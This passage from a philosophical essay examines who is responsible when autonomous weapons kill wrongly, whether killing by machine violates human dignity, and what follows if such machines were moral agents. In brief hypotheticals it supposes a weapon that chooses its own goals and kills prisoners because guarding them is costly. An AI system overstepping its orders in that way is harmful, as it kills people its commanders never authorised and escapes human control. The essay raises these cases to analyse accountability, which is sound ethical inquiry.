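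He extends this to a machine that deliberately kills prisoners, because the commander also takes the risk that it will form a bad intention. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Sparrow's commander. She had control because she could choose whether to activate the weapon, and she could foresee that it might make errors when acting alone.

The reply shows that someone has a duty to explain. It doesn't show that anyone is to blame for the bombing, and Himmelreich doesn't claim that it does. He says blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence the commander had and whether she was reckless. Suppose two equally careful officers send identical weapons on identical patrols, and only one weapon bombs a column. If the officers control only the risk, they have done the same thing, and it is hard to see how a court could convict only one of them of a war crime.

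Some philosophers would still hold the officer responsible. They think people can be responsible for an outcome that depends partly on luck, as when a drunk driver happens to hit someone. But the driver was already doing wrong when he got into the car, and the officer may not have been.

On Himmelreich's view, a weapon's greater intelligence makes no difference to whether the commander must answer for sending it, since she can just as easily decide not to send it. Its intelligence does affect whether she is to blame, because a more reliable weapon is usually a more reasonable risk.

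### Failures that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller deny that every wrongful death needs a culprit. When a bridge collapses, the driver is to blame if he ignored a five-tonne limit and crossed in a seven-tonne truck, or the engineer if he put too much sand in the concrete. But if the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would take money that could do more good elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level.

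Autonomous weapons would have a tolerance level too. Governments would set it, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a drug worth selling.

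Civilians in an enemy country have not agreed to run this risk, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapons must expose those civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as engineers can make it. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam adds the danger that it might burst, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

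Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. Simpson and Müller show this with an example of 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, for an expected 40 deaths.

| Policy | What happens to each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | It stays at 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | It falls to 1 in a million | 20 |
| Protect most at the expense of some | It falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and rises to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
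| Protect half completely | It falls to zero for ten million people and to 1 in a million for the other ten million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but a million people could complain that their risk had risen fivefold for the sake of others. Nobody could make that complaint about the fourth. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the fourth policy, removing the risk to the soldiers they replace and lowering the risk to enemy civilians. But if the weapons put farmers carrying tools that look like rifles in more danger than before, they would resemble the third.

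The comparison with engineering works well for ordinary malfunctions, but a flood doesn't choose to destroy a bridge. If a machine bombed prisoners because guarding them was expensive, their relatives would hardly accept that nobody was to blame. Simpson and Müller say a failure can be blameless only if people have fixed the machine's goals. They would treat a machine that chose its own goals like a child soldier and blame whoever sent it. This raises again the difficulty about a machine with an excellent record.

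Still, suppose a commander knowingly uses a bad weapon that wrongly kills 50 people, and she is to blame for all 50 deaths. Another commander fights the same battles with an excellent weapon that wrongly kills five. Using it was entirely reasonable, so nobody is to blame for those deaths. If we cared only about having someone to blame, we would have to prefer the bad weapon, even though it wrongly kills 45 more people. A better weapon can therefore cause fewer wrongful deaths but more deaths that nobody is to blame for, and it would be perverse to count that against the machine. Sparrow's condition is more plausible as a reason that can be outweighed than as an absolute requirement.

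*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) agrees with Kahn that there is also a moral objection to refusing a more precise machine, even when the machine is less proven than the human alternative.

Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no crime, so he thinks the accountability gaps left by machines are a concern only if they are larger than the ones soldiers already leave. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that nobody can cleanly compare the two. Heller's comparison defeats the claim that any gap is intolerable, but an army's failure to investigate soldiers' mistakes does not excuse failing to investigate those of machines.

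### Agent or equipment

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard argues that the puzzle rests on a confusion about what the weapon is. An autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. If no one could have foreseen it, the deaths were an accident, like those from any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible, and it may also have rights that an army would violate by sending it to war.

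Robillard favours the view that the weapon is not an agent. He regards it as a kind of institution, a set of procedures that people designed, and thinks it makes no moral difference whether those procedures are carried out by software or by office workers. He worries that talk of a responsibility gap lets designers and commanders avoid examining their own part in what happened. This is persuasive for present weapons. The people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia could not easily excuse themselves by saying that its computer picked the final target.

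But someone can make his own choices and still be only partly responsible for them, as a ten-year-old is. Robillard denies that this could be true of a weapon, though he also allows that a weapon's responsibility could vary with its degree of autonomy. Even if a weapon and the people behind it share responsibility for a death, their shares may not add up to full responsibility. The boys who killed James Bulger were less responsible than adults would have been, but their parents did not become more responsible as a result.

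Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a similar view about language models. He argues that being responsible means having a place in a human practice in which others can challenge what you say, demand reasons and impose sanctions. A model doesn't gain that place by becoming more capable, so people remain accountable. Greater capability only makes it more harmful to treat a model as if it had that place. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines one.

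If Fenoglio is right, greater intelligence doesn't affect whether the machine is responsible. Even then, a human being may not be responsible for every death the machine causes. A flood also has no place in human practices, and sometimes nobody is to blame for the deaths it causes. On Robillard's view, greater intelligence matters only if it helps make the weapon a genuine agent, in which case responsibility shifts to the weapon.

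### Signing in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) think a commander can fairly bear responsibility for what a machine chooses, even if she does not control the choice. Before the army uses such machines, a president or general would publicly agree to take the blame and punishment for whatever the machines do, which Champagne and Tonkens call a "blank check". The same person would get the credit if the machines behaved well. They point out that a ship's captain already accepts blame for what her officers do, even when no clear chain of causes connects her to it.

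They argue that she would not be a scapegoat, because she could refuse to sign. If nobody was willing to sign, the army should leave the machines in storage. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, which would test how much the officers trust the weapons. Someone who expects to go to prison for a massacre also has a strong reason to check the software.

The proposal's weakness is that consenting to punishment doesn't make a person guilty. If a man offers to serve his brother's sentence for murder, the court will refuse. The general differs from him because she decided to use the machines. But that decision already makes her responsible, as Himmelreich says, so her signature adds little to her guilt. It does make certain who must answer questions and pay. The agreement is therefore better at settling liability than blame, and only if some court has the power to enforce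 it against a president.

A more intelligent machine would not change what the signatory had agreed to. It would probably make her more willing to sign, because she would expect fewer massacres. That is reasonable if her confidence comes from good tests, but dangerous if it comes from the manufacturer's advertising.

### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible, and rejects all three. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command can resolve the problem because it distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. When a weapon operates within it, the weapon's creators and the military and civilian leaders in charge of it can share responsibility for what it does. Suppose a minister buys a weapon after rushed tests,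 a programmer leaves out a check for white flags, and an officer sends it into a town. All three did something wrong that contributed to the massacre that follows, even though nobody chose it.

Wood (2024) likewise argues that, despite the hype about autonomy, some person or group will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. He is surely right about the decision to deploy, but whether those people are to blame for everything that follows depends on how well they made that decision.

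Sharing responsibility can also make it disappear. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses group decisions for which no individual member is responsible. For example, three officials might vote on whether a weapon is reliable enough and whether an area is free of civilians, and agree to send the weapon if a majority says yes to each question. The first official says yes to both. The second trusts the weapon but thinks there may be civilians, and the third thinks the area is free of civilians but doesn't trust the weapon. Each question gets two yes votes, so they send the weapon, although two of the three officials had a reason not to. If it kills a family, those two can each say that they voted against one of the conditions, and the first can say that he could not have sent it alone.

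The paper cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that, in decisions of roughly this kind, responsibility can either have a gap or become fragmented unless one person determines the outcome. An army can avoid this more easily than a committee because it can require one officer to make the final decision. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes making humans responsible for choosing a certified system and a mapped area with a time limit, rather than for individual strikes. Someone would then have to answer for each of those choices.

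A more intelligent weapon doesn't remove anyone from the chain of command, but an army that trusts a weapon more will probably give it broader orders. If the order is "destroy the tanks in this field", most of the responsibility stays with the officer who picked the field. An order to "secure the province" leaves the weapon much more to decide, so whoever judged that it could handle such an order would have more to answer for.

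### Punishing the machine

An essay in The Gradient argues that future military robots could themselves deserve blame. Engineers could give them "machine guilt", an internal state that registers how wrong an action was and makes the robot change how it judges similar actions. Human criticism would trigger this state, which would serve some of the functions of human guilt without any pain. The robot would be sensitive to moral considerations only within its work, so it would not be a full moral agent.

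People may be readier to blame robots than Sparrow assumes. In one experiment, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. Experimenters secretly controlled it, but 71% of the participants thought it was acting on its own. Afterwards, 65% held it at least somewhat accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable at all. This bears on Danaher's worry that people who want retribution for a machine's crime may look for a human scapegoat if they don't think the machine deserves punishment. But blaming a robot over a game is very different from accepting its punishment as justice for a son's death.

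Whether punishing a robot makes sense depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to prevent further crimes, machine guilt might work, but so might a software update. Punishment meant to make the guilty suffer as they deserve cannot work on a machine that feels nothing. Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow on this. They consider the objection that courts punish companies, which also feel nothing, and answer that a fine works only because it hurts the people who would have had the money.

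Someone can be beyond punishment and still be responsible. A soldier who massacres a village and dies an hour later escapes punishment but is still responsible for the massacre. Sparrow could answer that the soldier was at least the kind of being we could have punished. If that answer is right, greater intelligence alone will not make a machine responsible, because it must also be able to suffer. But if The Gradient's essay is right, a machine intelligent enough to understand criticism and correct itself could bear some blame without being conscious.

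### What the law can do for the victims

Convicting someone of a war crime normally requires criminal intent, which a machine cannot form in the legal sense. If an officer sends a weapon to kill prisoners, a court can convict her because she has the intent herself, but it is harder to convict anyone when nobody intended the crime.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines whether command responsibility could fill this gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty if she should have known about her subordinates' crimes and failed to act. The paper points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give her no warning before the harm is done. Knowing the weapon's documented weaknesses may therefore not be enough to show that she should have known what it would do. Greater speed and autonomy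 make the legal gap harder to close, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes.

The law can still hold the state responsible. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts," modeled on civil law, where someone who causes harm may have to pay for it without having committed a crime. A state could then compensate a family without waiting for a court to find an officer guilty.

Money is only part of what victims are owed. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) discusses victims' right to a remedy, which includes a hearing before an independent and impartial body as well as reparations. It argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility by dividing up the decision. A state that paid quickly but revealed nothing would deny relatives the answer Sparrow thinks they deserve. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*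 warns that a state could keep all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility but disclose none of it to its citizens.

A more intelligent weapon might help explain a death. Unlike an artillery shell, it could record what its sensors detected, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so its account of an attack would be weak evidence of what caused the attack. Investigators would also need the raw sensor data, the test results and the commander's orders. With those, they could tell the victim's family who sent the weapon, what that person knew about its faults and why she used it anyway.

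## Whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity

Suppose a dead soldier's family learns which officer sent the weapon, what the officer knew and why the attack was lawful. They may still feel that a machine should not have killed him. People who try to turn this feeling into an argument usually appeal to human dignity.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns objects to fully autonomous weapons however well they choose their targets. He thinks such a weapon violates the rights of the people it kills even when they are lawful targets, and even if using it would save many other lives. This is why the dignity argument appeals to campaigners. Rosert and Sauer, who warned campaigners against relying on arguments about the danger to civilians, think only dignity can support a general ban.

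Sharkey (2019) distinguishes several meanings of "dignity" in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. A judge has the dignity of an office, and Nelson Mandela had the dignity of someone who behaves honourably in terrible conditions. People can lack or lose either kind. The dignity in this debate is a worth that all human beings have equally and cannot lose, though others can fail to respect it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complains that people often use the word to end a discussion, when calling an act an affront to dignity only repeats that it is wrong. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) therefore asks anyone who says a weapon violates dignity to explain what wrong it does, to whom and how.

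### One man, three deaths

An enemy lieutenant is unloading shells from a truck at the edge of an orchard. He is a lawful target, he isn't surrendering, and there are no civilians nearby. An explosion kills him instantly. It could have come about in any of these ways:

- A soldier behind a wall 300 metres away sees him and fires a small missile.
- An officer 500 kilometres away sees the truck in a satellite picture and sends a missile to its coordinates.
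- An officer activates an autonomous weapon with orders to attack ammunition trucks within ten square kilometres, and an hour later it finds this one.

If the warhead is the same each time, the lieutenant cannot tell these deaths apart, and Birnbacher infers that the difference does not matter to victims. Lim (2019) doubts this in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*. His counterexample is *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. The producers are humiliating Truman even though he feels no humiliation, so it is possible to wrong people in ways they never notice.

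The military analyst Paul Scharre objects that there is "no legal, ethical, or historical tradition" of granting enemies a dignified death in war. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* answers that the dignity argument is about the respect people owe one another even when they kill, not about whether robots make death more horrible.

Birnbacher also leaves soldiers out of the question of dignity, because they take part in the war. Zając thinks this is a mistake. Enemy soldiers may kill the lieutenant, but not by treachery or with a weapon designed to cause needless suffering. The lieutenant keeps some rights about how he is killed, and an autonomous weapon might violate one of them.

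Birnbacher does accept that civilians living under unpredictable weapons that only the other side has may suffer such dread that it violates their dignity, as torture does. But ordinary drones can cause the same dread, and a machine that reliably spared civilians should cause less.

The death by autonomous weapon differs from both of the others only in that no human picked this truck. Anyone who makes a dignity argument against autonomous weapons alone has to explain why that matters.

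### Treated as an object

Heyns says nobody may treat a human being as a mere instrument, as a slaveholder does, or as worthless, as happens in many massacres. He thinks an autonomous weapon reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed". Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, whom Sharkey quotes, say that letting a programmed machine decide to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity. Germany told a UN meeting in 2014 that even in war, human beings must not become "simple objects of machine action".

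The army that kills the lieutenant isn't using him for anything, so the comparison with slavery fails. According to Zając, it doesn't treat him as worthless either. It attacks him as a threat, and a lawful attacker, human or machine, must stop when the threat ends. The attacker has to spare a disabled man but doesn't have to spare a disabled truck, so a weapon that follows this rule treats the lieutenant differently from the truck he is unloading.

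Zając adds that an aggressor who has made himself a threat cannot complain about the consequences. This is less convincing, because the lieutenant may be defending his own country. But if he is, being killed by the soldier behind the wall wrongs him as much as being killed by the machine.

Heyns also says that the software reduces its targets to ones and zeros. But the missile officer reduced the lieutenant to a pair of coordinates, and she may not know that he exists. The soldier behind the wall probably saw little more than a uniform. People who kill in war nearly always ignore most facts about the person they kill. Defenders of Heyns's complaint can fairly answer that the soldier could have noticed more, while a simple drone looks only for the features in its target description. That difference is real, but it changes the complaint to one about whether anybody considered the man.

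### Nobody considered this life

Heyns argues that because each life is unique, every decision to use deadly force is a new one, and somebody must consider whether force is really necessary in that case. He draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds to it, so they cannot pass that authority on to a machine.

Heyns supports this with two comparisons from law. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because of the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because legislators had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a certain category of people could be killed. A mandatory death sentence has the same fault, because it prevents the judge from considering the individual defendant.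 Whoever activates an autonomous weapon also decides in advance that people who fit a description will die.

Both comparisons differ from the orchard case in important ways. The passengers threatened nobody, and a convicted prisoner is already in a cell, so there is time to consider his case. As Heyns acknowledges, the law of war lets commanders target people by their status without identifying which individuals pose an immediate threat. An officer who shells a wood full of enemy troops doesn't consider each man in it. If this doesn't violate their dignity, it is hard to see why the autonomous weapon violates the lieutenant's.

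Heyns calls killing without human deliberation arbitrary. Zając replies that a process cannot be arbitrary if it reliably gives the answers that experts in the law of war would give. Zając is right if "arbitrary" means haphazard, but Heyns also wants a person to make the decision. He thinks we would reject computers as judges even if lawyers couldn't tell their rulings from a human judge's. Many people would agree with him about courts. But an accused person can answer the charge at trial and is owed reasons by the judge, while the lieutenant has no part in the decision to kill him, whether a person or a machine makes it.

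Heyns could accept a weapon that enters a building and kills one commander without a further human decision, provided a person has identified the commander and the weapon strikes soon after launch. So he objects to the machine choosing the victim, not to it doing the killing. This position is coherent and separates the missile from the autonomous weapon in the orchard. But it does little for the lieutenant's dignity, because the missile officer chose his truck and would have chosen it whoever was unloading it.

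### No one to appeal to

The victim of an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns admits that soldiers seldom get that chance in modern war, but he thinks it matters that the hope has never disappeared completely. Autonomous weapons also remove the human discretion that sometimes protects people like the soldier washing at the stream. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

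Zając thinks this is the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections to the weapons. He also thinks that mercy has drawbacks. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant saw enemy troops escaping across a bridge and didn't have the heart to turn his artillery on them. He expected to capture them soon, but over the following week his men had to face them again in some of the most desperate fighting of the war.

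Junior soldiers know less than Grant did about the wider battle, so Zając expects their acts of mercy to do more harm than good on average, if their army's goals are worth achieving. Grant's mercy endangered men who were fighting against a slaveholders' rebellion, but Stigler was serving Nazi Germany, and his mercy saved men who were fighting against it. Replacing soldiers with machines would prevent such acts of mercy in unjust armies as well as just ones.

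It is also unclear how a lack of mercy could wrong anyone, since mercy is by definition more than a person can demand. Defenders can compare mercy to pardons. No prisoner has a right to a pardon, but if a country abolished the power to grant them, its prisoners could reasonably complain. Likewise, the lieutenant might have a claim that somebody should be able to spare him, even if nobody has a duty to do so.

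This is a good answer, but it counts against the missile too. The missile officer could decide to spare the truck, but she cannot hear the lieutenant or see his face, and he cannot appeal to the missile after it is launched. Someone who wants to preserve mercy in war should worry about distance at least as much as autonomy.

### What the choice of weapon expresses

Sparrow had earlier argued that respect requires someone to be held responsible for a death. In 2016 he turned to the attitude behind the killing. He started from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". Sparrow says that when a machine launches an attack, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, so the relationship between persons that Nagel requires is missing.

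Sparrow recognized the obvious reply that if the weapon is a tool rather than an agent, the officer who activates it has the same relationship to the lieutenant as one who launches a missile. Nagel's standard may also demand less than Sparrow thought. Skerker and colleagues read it as a rule about why someone is targeted, which a sophisticated machine could follow. Under this rule, an attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and not for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area.

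Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Armies may not mutilate the enemy's dead, even though the dead feel nothing, because people understand mutilation as contempt. He thinks people also see sending a robot to kill as contempt, and he takes public revulsion as evidence. If he is right, the weapon is evil in itself, no matter how few civilians it kills.

Jenkins and Purves reply in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if an army may send soldiers, and machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with our ordinary understanding of respect. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow criticises the usual explanation of why some weapons are evil in themselves, which is that nobody can use them without breaking the rules that protect civilians. Even anti-personnel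 mines can be harmless to civilians if an army fences them off around a base. According to Skerker and colleagues, he also argues that sparing civilians doesn't show respect for the people the weapon kills. He is right, since treating some people well doesn't make up for disrespecting others. But Skerker and colleagues answer that the other weapons people call evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause gratuitous suffering, and autonomous weapons need not.

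The comparison with mutilation is also weaker than it looks. Mutilating a corpse has no military use, so it is hard to see as anything but disrespectful. An army might send a machine just to keep its own soldiers alive, and would do so even against an enemy it admired. People also interpret the same act differently. Some communities leave their dead for vultures as a last act of generosity, which others would regard as desecration. Sparrow accepts that respect is partly a matter of convention. If people came to see machines as the careful way to fight, his argument would no longer hold, and they might consider it disrespectful to send frightened conscripts instead.

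Heyns thinks the weapons also threaten the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, because dignity includes making moral choices and being responsible for them. But the officer who activates a weapon still makes such a choice. Heyns's concern is more persuasive when applied to a whole society. People who have experienced war tell their children and grandchildren about the suffering it caused, and a country that left the killing to machines might gradually lose that knowledge.

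### The soldier in the comparison

So far the soldier behind the wall has had the benefit of the doubt. We have assumed that he could grasp what he was taking from the lieutenant. Johnson and Axinn say that robots, which have no emotions, cannot realise the enormity of killing the wrong person. Lim sets out the argument behind such remarks roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon has no emotions.
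2. A killer that has no emotions kills disrespectfully.
3. Killing someone disrespectfully is wrong.
4. It is therefore wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill anyone.

Lim disputes the second premise by pointing out that soldiers differ in how much they feel and, in battle, hardly have time to reflect on the gravity of what they are doing. If a respectful killing requires such reflection, the reason for banning machines would also rule out most soldiers. Emotion can also lead soldiers to kill the wrong people. In July 2007 an American helicopter gunner in Iraq killed a group of people that included Reuters journalists after mistaking a camera for a gun. Lim quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that the gunner's emotions may have shaped what he saw.

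Heller makes a similar attack on nearly all criticism of autonomous weapons that appeals to humanity. He says the critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, isn't overcome by fear or rage, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that no one is like this, especially in combat.

In their 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of technophilic reasoning. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz 2023) had already challenged the idea that dispassionate killing is an improvement. It points out that people have long associated systematic killing with some of the darkest episodes in history, yet now increasingly present it as desirable. This warning is useful because, although soldiers commit some of their crimes in a rage, the organisers of the largest massacres often worked calmly from lists. A machine's lack of anger is therefore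 reassuring only if its orders are decent.

Heller replies that a machine only has to comply with the law as well as soldiers would, not perfectly. That standard is fair when the worry is that machines will break the law, but it doesn't answer Heyns, who objects even to lawful killings by machines.

Heller's criticism does leave defenders of dignity with an awkward choice. They could require that the killer actually weigh the life he is taking, but many soldiers don't. Skerker and colleagues require only that the killer be capable of it, which nearly all soldiers are and machines may not be. But then the lieutenant's dignity may depend on an ability that his killer never used.

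### A killer that feels nothing

Several of these complaints may rest on a simpler idea, that it is wrong for something without experiences to kill a being that has them. Heyns comes close to this when he says that "bloodless" entities should not decide whether to spill human blood.

If being killed by something without experiences violated human dignity, bullets would violate it too, so the wrong must be in letting such a thing choose the victim. But suppose a patrol sets off an avalanche above a pass that only enemy troops use. The snow and the enemy's timetable determine who dies, and few people would say that this violates the dead men's dignity. An avalanche arguably doesn't choose anyone, but if choosing takes a mind, a machine without experiences might not choose anyone either.

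On this view, the killer must be conscious and must also grasp what the victim's life is worth to the victim. Skerker and colleagues think an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs to kill them, even though dogs have experiences. A machine might have read everything written about death and be able to predict exactly how the lieutenant's family will grieve. It would still lack the necessary understanding, just as a person born blind could learn all the facts about colour without knowing what it is like to see it.

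If being killed by a machine violates human dignity only because the machine feels nothing, then making the machine more intelligent does not by itself remove the objection. Two weapons that always reached the same judgments and made the same plans would be equally intelligent, even if only one of them had experiences. The objection would still apply to the other.

Lim questions whether we may assume that a machine feels nothing. Creatures with very different brains can feel pain, so what matters may be how a system is organised and not what it is made of. He compares saying that machines could only simulate emotions to saying that aeroplanes only simulate flight because they don't flap their wings. However, we have no test for whether a machine feels grief that is comparable to checking whether an aeroplane has reached Paris. If Lim is right, engineers might create experience while trying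 to create intelligence, perhaps without knowing it. But they might also build an even more intelligent machine that works on different principles and feels nothing.

It is also unclear how much a weapon's consciousness would help the victim. A weapon engineered to suffer for a week after each killing would hardly show the lieutenant more respect. To do that, its suffering would have to come from understanding what he loses by dying, and that understanding would have to be able to stop it from firing. Such a weapon could consider him and spare him out of pity, but consciousness could also bring back the fear and hatred that Arkin hoped to remove from the battlefield.

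### What greater intelligence would leave unanswered

Most of the complaints have one part that a more intelligent machine could answer and another part that it could not.

| Complaint | What greater intelligence could supply | What it could not supply by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon treats him as an object | Attention to more than a target description, such as the fact that he is running away | A killer that values him as a person |
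| Nobody considered his life | A decision that takes account of his particular situation | A human being who made the decision |
| He cannot appeal for mercy | Restraint when his death would achieve little, if the army allows it | Compassion |
| The weapon expresses contempt | A good record, which might change how people see such weapons | Respect, as long as people still see the weapon as an insult |
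| The killer feels nothing | Nothing, unless experience comes with it | Experience |

The versions in the right-hand column don't depend on the machine's intelligence. They are harder to defend, because they would apply even if the machine treated the lieutenant exactly as a considerate soldier would. Asaro says that the law of war presupposes human combatants. Lim replies that this only restates the conclusion, unless someone can explain what about humans makes killing by them different. Understanding and feeling are the obvious candidates, but soldiers don't always use them. The demand for a human decision would still apply even if machines had both, so it is the version that depends least on intelligence and most needs a further reason.

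Sharkey, who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and perhaps war itself. Since people also disagree about what dignity means, she regards it as one of many reasons for a ban, and "not the most compelling". She relies more on the argument that machines cannot recognise civilians or understand what people are doing. Her judgment about dignity seems right, but the argument she prefers is weaker than it was in 2019, because machines have since improved at some of those tasks.

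Heyns accepts that refusing to use these weapons could lead to more deaths. He compares the refusal to the ban on torture, which holds even when torture might save lives. But torture does something terrible to its victim that a lawful alternative would not. If the army uses the missile instead of the autonomous weapon, the lieutenant's only gain is that an officer chose his truck. That may matter, and an army with two equally accurate weapons could reasonably prefer the one whose targets a person selects.

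But suppose a family of four lives in a farmhouse beside the orchard, and only the autonomous weapon would spare them. Heyns would say their dignity is at stake too, because everyone is worse off in a world where machines may decide who dies. He may be right about that, but it is hard to believe that the family should die to prevent a machine from making one more such decision.

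## What follows if the machine is itself a moral agent

Suppose an autonomous weapon spares a family because it understands why their lives matter, and would deserve blame for killing them. It may also have experiences. Nobody has shown that such a machine exists, but several objections to autonomous weapons rest on the claim that a machine is not a moral agent. Those objections should no longer apply to a machine that is one.

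A moral agent might still be unconscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines AI systems that pick out what matters morally in a situation and act on it, but experience nothing. In another article, summarised by the MINT Lab, a philosophy research group, Semler argues that a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and that none of this requires consciousness. Skerker and colleagues disagree about understanding because they think only a being that values its own life can grasp what someone else loses by dying.

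| Objection | A moral agent without experiences | A moral agent with experiences |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot tell whom it may kill | May still fail, like a conscientious soldier with bad eyesight | May still fail |
| It cannot judge morally | Meets the objection | Meets it |
| It cannot act for the right reasons | Meets it, unless having reasons takes experience | Meets it when its reasons are good |
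| Nobody is to blame | Meets it, unless blame requires the ability to suffer | Meets it |
| The killer feels nothing | Does not meet it | Meets it |
| A human being must decide | Does not meet it | Does not meet it |

Semler argues that some decisions call for more than moral agency, so it can matter which of the two machines makes them. An unconscious agent feels no emotions and has no welfare of its own, which matters in relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks the dignity objection is really about this difference, but concludes that the best-known arguments don't show that being killed by an unconscious machine necessarily violates anyone's dignity.

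### Machines that would be soldiers

Most of the objections would not apply to a conscious machine, but if it could suffer in the way Sparrow requires for punishment, it would also have moral claims on us. Its destruction in battle would be a death, and "our machines would have become our soldiers". He calls this a paradox because armies wanted robots so they could fight without losing soldiers.

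The paradox removes one reason for building such machines, but not Arkin's. If an army would lose ten machines in an attack where it would otherwise lose ten soldiers, it spares nobody on its own side. But if the machines would wrongly kill twenty fewer civilians, it still has a strong reason to send them. The machines might also have less to lose than soldiers. If technicians can restore a destroyed machine from last night's copy, it may lose only a day's memories. But a soldier would take little comfort in hearing that an exact copy would replace him, and it is unclear why a machine should feel differently.

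An army might try to escape the paradox by building a machine that it could blame but that couldn't suffer. The robots with "machine guilt" in The Gradient's essay are meant to be of this kind, so nobody would owe them anything for their own sake. But Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing ever goes well or badly for it. If he is right, engineers would have to limit the machine's autonomy as well as make it unable to suffer. Limiting its autonomy would also weaken the reason to blame it for what it does.

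Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues against building these weapons whether or not they could bear moral responsibility. A machine whose capacities differ greatly from ours could not bear it, so it should not decide to kill. A machine with capacities like ours could, but making such a being only to send it to war would be like creating slaves. He allows exceptions for simple weapons whose workings their operators fully understand and can explain to a court.

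Armies already send human beings to war, but Zárdai argues that soldiers have usually had a life before the army and can hope for one afterwards. They may be supporting a family or saving to start a business, while a machine made for combat would have nothing else. Making the machine doesn't entitle an army to treat it worse, either. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that we would probably have extra obligations to a humanlike machine because it owed its existence to us.

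Engineers could perhaps make the machine enjoy its work. Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* opposes creating such willing servants. The human equivalent would be a state that raised orphans to want nothing except combat. They might be happy, but we would still think the state had wronged them by choosing their desires to suit itself. It would be better to give the machine a full life with a period of military service, a possibility Zárdai mentions but leaves aside. The army would then have to recruit machines that could prefer to do something else, and could no longer order them in bulk from a factory.

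Zárdai also expects humanlike machines to bring back fear, boredom, anger and the urge to flee, and to perform no better than people. He argues that a machine that processed information much more efficiently would probably process it differently from us, which would cast doubt on whether it was responsible. This part of his case is weaker. A surgeon with unusually fast reflexes is as responsible as a slow one, so a difference in speed alone doesn't show that a machine isn't responsible.

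### Programming a conscience

Jenkins and Purves reach a similar dilemma by asking how anyone could program a machine to make moral decisions reliably. An unconscious machine would lack empathy and other capacities that people seem to need for such decisions. A sergeant at a checkpoint may see that an old man is trembling from fear and isn't hiding anything, partly because she knows what fear is like. Making machines more like us would reduce this worry, but then we would be creating agents to serve us, and those agents might have moral standing. Jenkins and Purves conclude that we face serious difficulties whether or not the machines are conscious.

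The first half of the dilemma has weakened since 2016. Language models give sensible answers to many moral questions, and we can see this without knowing whether they feel anything. They are still too biased for an army to rely on, but it is not obvious that the ability to feel would correct a bias such as their tendency to answer "no".

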